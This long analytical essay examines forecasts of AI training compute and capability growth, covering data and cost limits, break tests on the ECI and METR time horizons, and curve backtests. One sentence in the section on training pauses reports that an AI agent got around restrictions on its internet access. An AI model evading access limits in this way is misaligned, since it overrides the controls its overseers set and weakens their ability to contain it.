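The BIC strongly favours the break, but it somewhat overstates the evidence, because a high-ranking model affects which later models can enter the top ten. The break also improved predictions of left-out data only slightly, reducing the mean squared error from 0.53 to 0.51. That test leaves out data from throughout the period, so the trend is usually fitted to later models as well as earlier ones, while a forecaster has only the earlier ones.

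Epoch AI also checked whether growth of 4 to 5 times a year could reproduce the training compute of recent models. Starting from GPT-3, that growth gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. But this was not a backtest, because Epoch AI had used GPT-4 to estimate the growth rate. With only the data up to June 2020, its two main estimates of the growth rate would have been 3.2 and 6.9 times a year. These imply 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. The actual figure, about 5 × 10^25, lies between them, but the higher is 15 times the lower.

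Grok 4 provides a better test, because it appeared a year after Epoch AI made its recommendation:

| Growth estimate | Starting point | Forecast for July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-month doubling (2018) | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 2.6 × 10^31 | About 50,000 times too high |
| 9.9-month doubling (2022) | Large-scale trend, February 2022 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 35 times too low |
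| 4 to 5 times a year (2024) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4.5 to 6.5 × 10^26 | 10% too low to 30% too high |

Only Epoch AI offered its growth rate as a baseline for the future. Its task was by far the easiest, because its forecast reached less than two years beyond Gemini Ultra, while the first forecast had to cover almost eight years. The result is still impressive, given that a small error in the growth rate would have been forgivable.

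### The largest model and the best model

Until 2025, each new generation in OpenAI's GPT series used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

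The reason was a change in training methods. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). For most models, pre-training had used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways of using post-training to make models better at reasoning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques could achieve the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer spends $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, and still spends $2 million on post-training.

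OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments and more data, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors to release something soon. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore put more post-training into a smaller model, GPT-5. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably still took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

This change affected the best models more than the largest ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. An accurate forecast of the largest run could therefore still mislead someone who wanted to know how much compute the best model would need.

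Epoch AI expected growth to return to its old trend because post-training was a small part of total compute and developers could not expand it so quickly for long. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth would then require a larger total budget.

This prediction is hard to check. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no reliable public figure for its training compute. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year would have produced a run of at least 2 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth had slowed or developers had stopped disclosing enough to estimate their training compute, and we can't tell which from the list of known runs.

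*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an article on the forum LessWrong, unofficially estimates that one closed model from 2026 used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute. That would be somewhat below the trend, but a twofold error in the estimate could explain the gap. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still reported that training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020. Because this figure is an average over six years, a recent slowdown would lower it only gradually, and would not lower it at all if the newest models had no compute estimates.

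Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. This could bias the trend, since the companies with the largest training runs may also be the most secretive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead presents estimates of how much computing capacity each of five leading developers uses. These can show whether a company has enough capacity for a larger run, but not whether it carried one out.

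### When does the text run out?

Training sets have grown more slowly than compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so GPT-3 must have trained on about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two openly released models from 2025, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. This is a 50-fold increase in five years, or 2.2-fold a year. If developers enlarge models and training sets in equal proportion, compute grows with the square of the data. Compute would then grow about 4.8-fold a year, which is close to its actual fivefold growth.

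People don't write new text nearly that fast. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training sets with the total stock of public human text. If a training set has D tokens and grows by a factor g each year, it will equal a stock of S tokens after

ln(S/D) / ln g

years. With D at 15 trillion, g at 2.2 and a stock of, say, 300 trillion, this takes 3.8 years from 2025. If the stock were three times as large, it would take only 1.4 years longer. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure of the stock and still predict the date fairly well.

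The first version of the paper, in 2022, predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. The 2024 revision forecasts that training sets will become as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers "overtrain" their models, which means using more text than is optimal for a given amount of compute.

Two findings had increased the usable stock. Developers had learned that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and scientific papers, which are much scarcer. They had also learned that a model could train on the same text several times without much loss.

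Training sets kept growing through 2025, so the first forecast was too pessimistic about how long developers could keep enlarging them. Developers may well have used most of the text that the 2022 version counted as high-quality, but this mattered much less once they could use other text. The revised forecast can't be scored yet. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a large model in 2026 still has enough data and that one in 2028 will need 4.5 times as much as is available. Both estimates depend on guesses about closed models, whose developers rarely say how much text they used.

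Backtests on past training sets cannot reveal this limit. Suppose a model trains on half of all usable text. Its training set would still be exactly on the log-linear trend, but at 2.2-fold growth a year, a model on that trend would need all usable text less than eleven months later. A forecast that growth will stop at the limit therefore does as well in a backtest as a forecast that growth will continue, and we can choose between them only by estimating how much text exists.

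Reaching the limit also might not slow AI progress. Villalobos and colleagues discuss training on model-generated text, learning from other kinds of data, and using data more efficiently. A forecaster could correctly predict that human text will run out and still be wrong to predict that training compute will stop growing.

### Forecasts from cost and chips

Lohn and Musser made a similar argument about cost. At Google's advertised prices, one petaflop/s-day cost about $450, so a model on the 3.4-month trend would have cost $450 million by the end of 2021. Such a model would have cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar had doubled every two years, the cost would still have passed US GDP by May 2027.

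They also estimated that, if the trend had continued, training a single model by the end of 2025 would have required every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had underestimated the number of chips by a factor of ten, that point would have come only a year later.

These calculations were right that the 3.4-month trend could not continue. Less than two months after OpenAI published the trend, Carey (2018) had already warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

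Lohn and Musser expected progress to rely much more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute. But the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. They estimated that a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would need at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and Gemini Ultra used more than that within two years. They also reported doubts that developers could spread the training of such models over many more chips, but developers later did so.

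The calculation ruled out only one growth rate. At the rate that followed, about 4.2-fold a year, the cost of the largest run would have stayed below US output until the early 2030s, even at constant prices. So the limits Lohn and Musser described allowed roughly another decade of very fast growth.

Budgets also grew more than they expected. They thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson. No known training run has cost that much, but Epoch AI estimates that the developer Anthropic alone was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023.

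Their institution, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), later made a similar argument. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* noted that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly than in the 2010s, which fits Epoch AI's results. It also suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing, which now looks wrong. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, also considered cost and hardware limits but concluded that growth could continue for a long time. After allowing for better algorithms, it thought models could eventually have the equivalent of a million times GPT-4's compute. Forecasters who agree on which limits matter can therefore still disagree about how far away those limits are.

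*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that land regulation, energy production and construction times would limit scaling. GPT-5 itself then used less compute than its predecessor, but mainly because of new post-training methods, so the drop should not count as support for the forecast.

### Limits that could matter next

Causal arguments are more useful when they include a new growth rate as well as a reason for change. According to Epoch AI, training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by about 49% a year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the observed rate. If developers stopped increasing their budgets, compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

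Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year, and it considers runs of much more than a year unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 4.8-fold to about 3.4-fold a year. Developers could avoid this slowdown by building larger clusters more quickly or by using several sites at once, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

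Data centres may set a limit sooner. The largest known data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so at a third of full speed the whole site could perform about 4.3 × 10^27 operations (FLOP) in 100 days. Training compute that grows fivefold a year from Grok 4 would reach that amount in late 2026 and 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP by July 2027, which would take about 290 days at the same site.

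According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which also covers research on data centres, no site will have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects a return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028. A forecaster could reasonably expect the largest training run to fall below the trend for a while and then catch up, a more specific prediction than any break test could give. This prediction would be wrong if a developer combined several sites or trained at lower precision, which lets chips work faster.

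Chip production constrains the growth of training runs more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds and the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run's share of newly sold computing power doubles every year. If the largest run used 1% of one year's new supply, the largest run five years later would use 32%.

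Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the leading developers still use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so their compute can grow faster than chip production if they take a larger share. This may stop working within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on how quickly manufacturers can expand production. The argument has the same form as Lohn and Musser's, but it uses a slower trend and allows for several years of expansion first.

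### Decisions to pause

A company can also decide to stop training. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks in August 2026. The unofficial fact sheet *GPT-6* gives the dates as 14 to 28 August. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

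If compute normally grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay lowers it by about 6% at any later date, which is far too little to detect when individual estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. A six-month delay would lower it by a factor of 2.2. But OpenAI's chip supply can keep growing during a pause, so the company might make up the loss with a larger run afterwards, leaving a temporary gap but no change in the long-term trend.

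These decisions are especially hard to forecast from the compute series because they depended on safety incidents and on how the company judged them. A forecaster would do better to ask what might cause another pause and how long it might last. She has very few past cases, and none shows what would happen if several companies stopped for a year.

### Which kind of evidence comes first?

The slowdown around 2018 allows a comparison between break tests and arguments from causes. Epoch AI's best estimate is that growth changed in January 2018, four months before OpenAI published the 3.4-month trend. In July 2018, Carey gave a good causal reason to expect that trend to end. By contrast, Sevilla and colleagues still thought in 2022 that the slower growth of the largest models might be noise, and Epoch AI reported strong statistical evidence of a slowdown only in 2024.

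Carey made her argument about six years earlier, but a forecaster could not have used it to predict growth of about fourfold a year. That required data from after the change. Epoch AI could estimate the new rate without knowing why growth had slowed. It suggested, without confidence, that early deep-learning projects had been small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could expand them quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

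If that explanation is right, the change was a one-off, because developers could use up the spare capacity only once. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year would then be a reasonable forecast until the next limit. If rising costs caused the slowdown instead, further slowdowns become more likely as training runs get more expensive. The compute series alone gives the same estimate of current growth either way, so forecasting how long that growth will last requires looking at budgets, chip orders and construction plans.

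## Did AI capability trends change in 2024?

The capabilities of the best AI models may have started improving faster in 2024. Epoch AI found that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with no obvious change in 2024.

After three years, forecasts based on the two rates differ by about 21 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

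### Two lines through 17 models

Epoch AI started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The index normally leaves out models from before 2023 because they have few benchmark results, but for this analysis Epoch AI included those with at least three results. It then kept only the models that had set a record, which left 17.

It fitted two lines to these 17 scores and required them to meet at the break. It tried 5,000 break dates, leaving out the earliest and latest 10% of the data, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the lowest squared error. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

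| | Parameters | Squared error | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two connected lines | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Both criteria favour the break. Epoch AI converts the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so the scores are 5.7 times as likely if there was a break as if there wasn't. This would raise an initial 50% probability of a break to 85%, or an initial 20% to 59%.

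Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from the frontier data, each the same size as the original, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all. Two lines had a lower AIC than one in 90% of the samples and a lower BIC in about 80%, so the result doesn't depend on one or two models. But every sample came from data that already seemed to contain a break, so resampling can't show how often a steady trend would produce an apparent break by chance.

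A similar exercise gave 90% intervals for the estimates:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 6 | 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 13 | 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

### How strong is the evidence?

The second slope reduces the squared error from 237 to 138. If someone had picked the date in advance, the F statistic would be (237 − 138)/(138/14), or about 10. The ordinary 5% critical value is 4.6, and the p-value is 0.007. The AIC values imply a similar likelihood-ratio statistic of 9.2, which is their difference of 5.2 plus the penalty of 4 for two extra parameters.

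But Epoch AI searched for the break date, so the test needs a higher critical value. Andrews's tables for the sup-F test give 8.68 at the 5% level and 12.16 at the 1% level when one coefficient changes and the search leaves out 15% of the data at each end. Leaving out only 10% raises both values a little. By this standard, the break is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

Those tables assume a long series and explanatory variables that don't trend. This series has 17 points, and its explanatory variable is time, which trends. A geometric bound that goes back to the statistician Harold Hotelling suits this case better. It corrects the single-date p-value by adding a term that depends on how much the shape of the bend changes as its date moves across the allowed range. For these 17 dates the extra term is about 0.035, so the corrected p-value is at most about 0.04. The bound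 still assumes independent, normally distributed errors, which a frontier series doesn't have.

Whether two lines score better than one also depends on how the break date is counted. Epoch AI counted it as one parameter, but the modified BIC that Boldea and Hall describe penalizes it as much as three coefficients. This raises the score for two lines from 47.0 to 52.6, which is worse than the single line's 50.4.

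I think counting the break date as one parameter is easier to defend here than usual. When two lines have to meet, moving the date slightly changes the fit only slightly, so the date behaves much like an ordinary coefficient. The heavier penalty makes more sense when the trend can jump. Still, evidence that favors a different model after a reasonable change in the penalty is moderate at best.

A smooth curve is another possibility. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 scores has a squared error of 180 and a BIC of 48.6, which puts it between the single line and the break. Epoch AI acknowledged that this analysis did not compare the break with smoothly accelerating growth. (It later compared eight curves by backtest, which the next section covers.)

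### A new trend or the end of a slow year?

The slope of 8.3 before the break is an average over two very different periods:

| Period | First and last record | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | Gopher (104.0) to GPT-4 (125.8) | 17.2 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 (125.8) to GPT-4 Turbo (127.3) | 1.4 |
| April 2024 to November 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.3) to Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 16.6 |

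On these scores, progress was about as fast before GPT-4 as it has been since April 2024, and unusually slow in the year between. A trend that bends at both dates has slopes of 14.5, 1.5 and 16.2 points a year. Its squared error is 91, and its BIC is 45.4, which is lower than the BIC for a single break even after counting both dates as parameters.

This doesn't establish that 2023 was a lull in an otherwise steady trend. The two dates were chosen by looking at the scores, and the early scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, runs from 82 to 110. But a lull fits the scores at least as well as an acceleration does, and a test that allows only one break can't represent a lull.

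Leaving out the four models from before 2023 makes the evidence for a bend in April 2024 look much stronger. The F statistic rises from 10 to about 35, because the line before the bend then covers only the slow year. But that line is fitted to just three models, two of which appeared within six weeks of each other.

Both readings imply the same recent growth rate, but they have different implications for what could happen next. If 2023 was a lull, growth could stall for a year again. If progress moved to a faster trend in 2024, the slow year was part of the old trend and is less relevant.

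In either case, the faster growth has lasted. Extending the two connected lines gives a forecast of 162.9 for 9 June 2026, while extending the single line gives 156.9. Claude Fable 5 set a new record that day, and Epoch AI's later data gave it a score of 162.5, with an interval from 159 to 166. Epoch AI had re-estimated the index by then, but it used the same two models to fix the scale. Extending only the last year or so of data would have been about as accurate, so this result is stronger evidence for the recent slope than for any particular date for the break.

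### Were reasoning models the cause?

The usual explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's interval for the break ends 24 days earlier, on 19 August, so taken literally it places the acceleration before the release of these models.

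The interval pins down the date of the bend less firmly than it appears to. Moving the bend to 12 September raises the squared error only from 138 to 159. The likelihood-ratio statistic for this comparison is 2.4, below the 2.7 needed to exclude that date at the 90% level.

Requiring the two lines to meet can also distort the estimated date of the change. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump, connected lines can't reproduce it, and the closest fit bends upward before the jump happens. Fitting separate lines to the models before o1-preview and to the rest gives slopes of 8.3 and 13.5, with a jump of 4.7 points in September 2024. The squared error is 133, slightly lower than for the April bend, with the same number of parameters. A jump in September and a bend in April therefore fit these scores about equally well.

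One of the 17 points also seems to have the wrong date. The analysis gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a release date in May 2024. Epoch AI's later data list a May version with a score of 127.2 and a September version with 132.7, so the original point apparently combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. With the correct dates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have held the record that summer. Substituting it for Gemini 1.5 Pro raises the F statistic to about 12 but moves the best date by only a few weeks.

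There is better evidence that reasoning models weren't the whole story. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the two kinds of model and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. This isn't a break test, because Epoch AI divided the models by type instead of searching for a date. But it lets us look at the older kind of model separately:

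| Record among non-reasoning models | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

These models gained 0.3 points in the first year and 11.1 in the second, so their progress also sped up in 2024. Reasoning models can explain this only indirectly, for example if developers were already using some of the same training techniques in their other models. Reasoning therefore accounts for only part of the acceleration, and a forecaster who attributes all of it to reasoning would be wrong to expect it to end when reasoning training stops producing gains.

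### Other measures of the same change

Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024 when they applied their detection method to real models. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 after it. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just under the factor of two they required to count an acceleration as detected.

Narrowly missing an arbitrary threshold isn't much evidence against an acceleration. Passing it wouldn't have been much evidence for one either, because their method often raised false alarms on artificial data. Their result hardly counts as a second confirmation, because the ECI uses their statistical method and the same collection of benchmarks.

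METR's time horizons are more independent because METR runs its own tasks. According to Ho and colleagues, METR found that their doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a 75% acceleration. Epoch AI estimated the acceleration at 40% and dated it to October 2024, six months after the break in the ECI.

People often illustrate this acceleration by fitting a trend from several start dates. Doing this with the record-setting models in Epoch AI's copy of the METR data, which ends in November 2025, gives:

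| Start of the data | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 | 6.2 months |
| 2023 | 13 | 5.7 months |
| 2024 | 11 | 4.6 months |
| 2025 | 7 | 4.9 months |

The first three rows show a steady acceleration, but the fourth doesn't fit that pattern. This kind of comparison isn't a test for a break in the trend, because the analyst chooses the start dates, perhaps after seeing the plot, and the later fits rely on fewer models. The samples also overlap, so the doubling time since 2019 already includes the fast growth since 2024, and the comparison understates any change.

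A break test on the whole series, using the same 15 models, fits two connected lines that bend in October 2024. The doubling time is 6.5 months before the bend and 4.6 months after it, a speedup of about 40%, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The F statistic is again about 10, but it could be anywhere from 8 to 13 because the table gives GPT-2's horizon to only two decimal places, as 0.04 minutes. So the evidence from METR's tasks is about as strong as the evidence from the ECI.

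If the two measures were independent, their agreement would be much stronger evidence of a break than either one alone, because both would be unlikely to suggest a break within six months of each other by chance. The agreement is weaker evidence if both measures have a similar flaw.

### Could both measures share a flaw?

Both measures combine easy tests with harder ones, because no single test can measure the gap between GPT-2 and a 2025 model. If the harder tests are better at separating strong models from slightly weaker ones, or happen to suit the newest models, progress may seem to speed up when the best models move from the easier tests to the harder ones.

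Measured growth in the ECI could speed up because the benchmarks changed, even if models kept improving at the same rate. Suppose that models have always improved by 8 points a year at general tasks and by 20 points a year at mathematics and coding. If the benchmarks for older models contained only general tasks, while mathematics and coding made up 60% of those for newer models, measured growth would rise from 8 points a year to about 15.

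The index has no built-in protection against overrepresenting one type of benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect count it twice. A wave of new reasoning benchmarks could therefore pull the index towards whatever reasoning models do best. The method estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models, which should correct for some of the difference between old and new tests, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as capability rises.

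METR's data contain a hint of a similar problem. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the time horizon doubled about seven times, and the average score on METR's tasks rose by 26 percentage points. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled nearly six times, and the average score rose by 39 points. The score therefore rose by about 4 points per doubling in the first period and 7 in the second. METR may have had fewer short tasks for each doubling in length. Or success on the longer tasks may rise more steeply with ability, in which case a single curve fitted to all the tasks could give the wrong rate of improvement.

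Still, the two flaws would have to be different. METR can give old and new models the same tasks, so benchmarks that appeared after 2024 can't explain the acceleration in time horizons. Something about the longer tasks would have to produce a similar effect at about the same time. That is possible, since the best models were reaching harder tests in both cases, but it makes the shared flaw a less simple explanation than it first seems.

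The speed-up among non-reasoning models is also evidence against the idea that new benchmarks merely favoured reasoning models. This evidence is weaker if those benchmarks favoured coding, because several of the non-reasoning models may also have been good at coding.

Researchers could test this directly by running models from 2022 and 2023 on the newer benchmarks, and recent models on older benchmarks that still have room for improvement. The comparison would then no longer depend on which models were run on which benchmarks. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to think that changes in the benchmarks exaggerated the acceleration, but less reasonable to be confident that they created all of it.

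### Does a bend in difficulty explain it?

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty, which seems to offer another explanation for the supposed break. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29.6 minutes in October 2024, so the best models spent the whole period before the break in the range where the scale is least reliable.

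However, the effect should make progress appear to slow in late 2024, not accelerate. If tasks of 3 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard, a model that can do the shorter ones needs only a small gain in ability to do the longer ones. Correctly measured horizons should therefore rise quickly while models cross this range and more slowly once they leave it.

METR's published horizons don't show the rapid crossing either, because METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, their estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. They also estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, and once rescaled, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996).

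So METR's plot may track models' ability better than it tracks how long a task they can complete. This matters for claims that a model can now do a day's work, but much less for whether growth changed in 2024, because a plot of the rescaled abilities would have nearly the same shape.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They note that the method estimates horizons without using release dates, so it doesn't build in the trend. But they warn that tasks that take people several days might turn out to be nearly equal in difficulty, or to get harder very quickly as they get longer. Either would make the time horizon trend appear to break in the future, even if ability kept improving at the same rate.

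### The same models with and without a break

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a more recent benchmark, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It tests how well AI models plan experiments in AI research. Each of its eight tasks sets a goal, such as training a better language model. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same one every time, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

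Two measures compare the models with the expert. The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares their final scores, regardless of computing time.

For each measure, Jaffe and Sherburn ran a sup-F test that kept at least three models on either side of the break:

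| Measure | Largest F | p-value | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 26.5 | Below 0.001 | 14.0 months, then 3.0 months |
| Performance multiplier | 7.2 | 0.12 | 14.6 months throughout |

Both statistics peaked on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, but only the first was significant. These F values aren't comparable with the ECI's value of 10, because Jaffe and Sherburn let both the level and the slope change.

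Jaffe and Sherburn's p-values address the question that Epoch AI's random samples left open. They calculated them with a bootstrap, repeating the whole search for a break on 3,000 artificial series with a single steady trend. Anyone could do the same with the 17 ECI scores, though this version of the bootstrap treats the errors as independent.

The timing of the break is less certain than its existence. Resampling the tasks and attempts placed the break in the compute multiplier at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4, released three months later, in 20%. The benchmark includes too few models from before 2025 to show whether the trend changed in 2024.

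One likely reason the same attempts by the same models give two different answers is that progress on a research task slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose the expert spends the last 20 of her 40 hours raising her score by 5%. A model that is only slightly better could reach her final score in half the time. Its compute multiplier would be 2, although its final score would be only a little higher than hers. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, fits this description, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 and a performance multiplier of 1.14.

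The compute multiplier also began to rise faster relative to the ECI. Jaffe and Sherburn found that it doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 points afterwards (p = 0.003), a change that would not have been visible from the ECI alone.

The right measure depends on the purpose. The compute multiplier is the better choice for estimating how much computation AI systems could save in research, and the break in its trend is worth taking seriously, although only ten months of data follow it. There is no clear reason yet to abandon the old trend for predicting how good the final results will be.

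## Choosing a growth curve for AI capabilities by backtest

A forecaster who accepts that AI progress sped up in 2024 still has to choose a curve to extend. She could continue the faster straight line, assume that progress will keep speeding up, or expect it to level off. In April 2026, Epoch AI used a backtest to compare eight curves, listed here roughly from slowest growth to fastest:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
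|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two if the BIC favours a break | Possibly one change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
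| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Progress that speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

Epoch AI tried these curves on four measures of capability. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The third was an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch AI built from individual questions in several benchmarks with a formula much like the ECI's. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models have five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools.

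For the ECI, the first forecast origin was June 2024, which leaves room for only three six-month test periods that don't overlap. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on four versions of each dataset, because companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster. In one version, it drew a line between successive records and scored the forecasts day by day, so that a burst of releases would not count extra. The main conclusions were the same for all four versions.

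The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several accelerating curves did almost as well, and Epoch AI said it could not determine a precise growth rate.

To decide which curves were close to the winner, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or blocks of 10% for daily data, and checked whether another curve then won. Any curve that won at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best performers, so with 20 or fewer observations, one win was enough. This is a sensible way to find rankings that depend on one model, but it can't show what would have happened if reasoning models had never arrived, because every trial includes their arrival.

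On WeirdML V2, a single line did best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Someone forecasting progress in legal advice, for example, has less reason to expect the same acceleration.

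### A curve nobody could have chosen in time

Each forecast in the backtest used only data from before its origin, but Epoch AI chose the list of curves in 2026. In June 2024, nobody outside the leading companies had much reason to propose separate lines for reasoning and other models. OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning models until three months later, so there was no data yet to fit the reasoning line to.

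A forecaster could first have estimated a separate slope for reasoning models in December 2024, when OpenAI's release of o1 gave her a second release date. With the scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the line through those two dates rises by 22 points a year. It would have predicted a record of 153.4 six months later, and the actual record was 148.8. A single line through all the records up to o1 would have predicted 142.2. The separate line would therefore have been a little more accurate even then, but she would have had to trust a line through only two points.

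The piecewise line is a fairer test of what a forecaster could have done, because it looks for a break in the data available at each origin and doesn't require anyone to know that reasoning models are coming. But it reacts late, like the break tests described earlier.

The split's win in the backtest is good evidence that something changed when reasoning models arrived, but weak evidence that choosing curves by their past accuracy would have led anyone to the right forecast. It is also little help in predicting the next change, because a forecaster would need to know which new kind of model needs its own line before there is any data to fit it.

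The split is simpler to use now because Epoch AI's later analysis treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so a forecast for the frontier uses only the reasoning line. In effect, the forecaster has dropped the data from before September 2024. The forecaster still has to judge whether the reasoning line will stay straight, and the early part of the backtest doesn't help with that.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

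None of the eight curves levels off towards a ceiling, so this backtest could not have favoured a plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid, a curve that does level off, to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues estimated it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

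Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These errors must be in squared minutes, because every horizon in the data was under three hours. A typical miss was therefore about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

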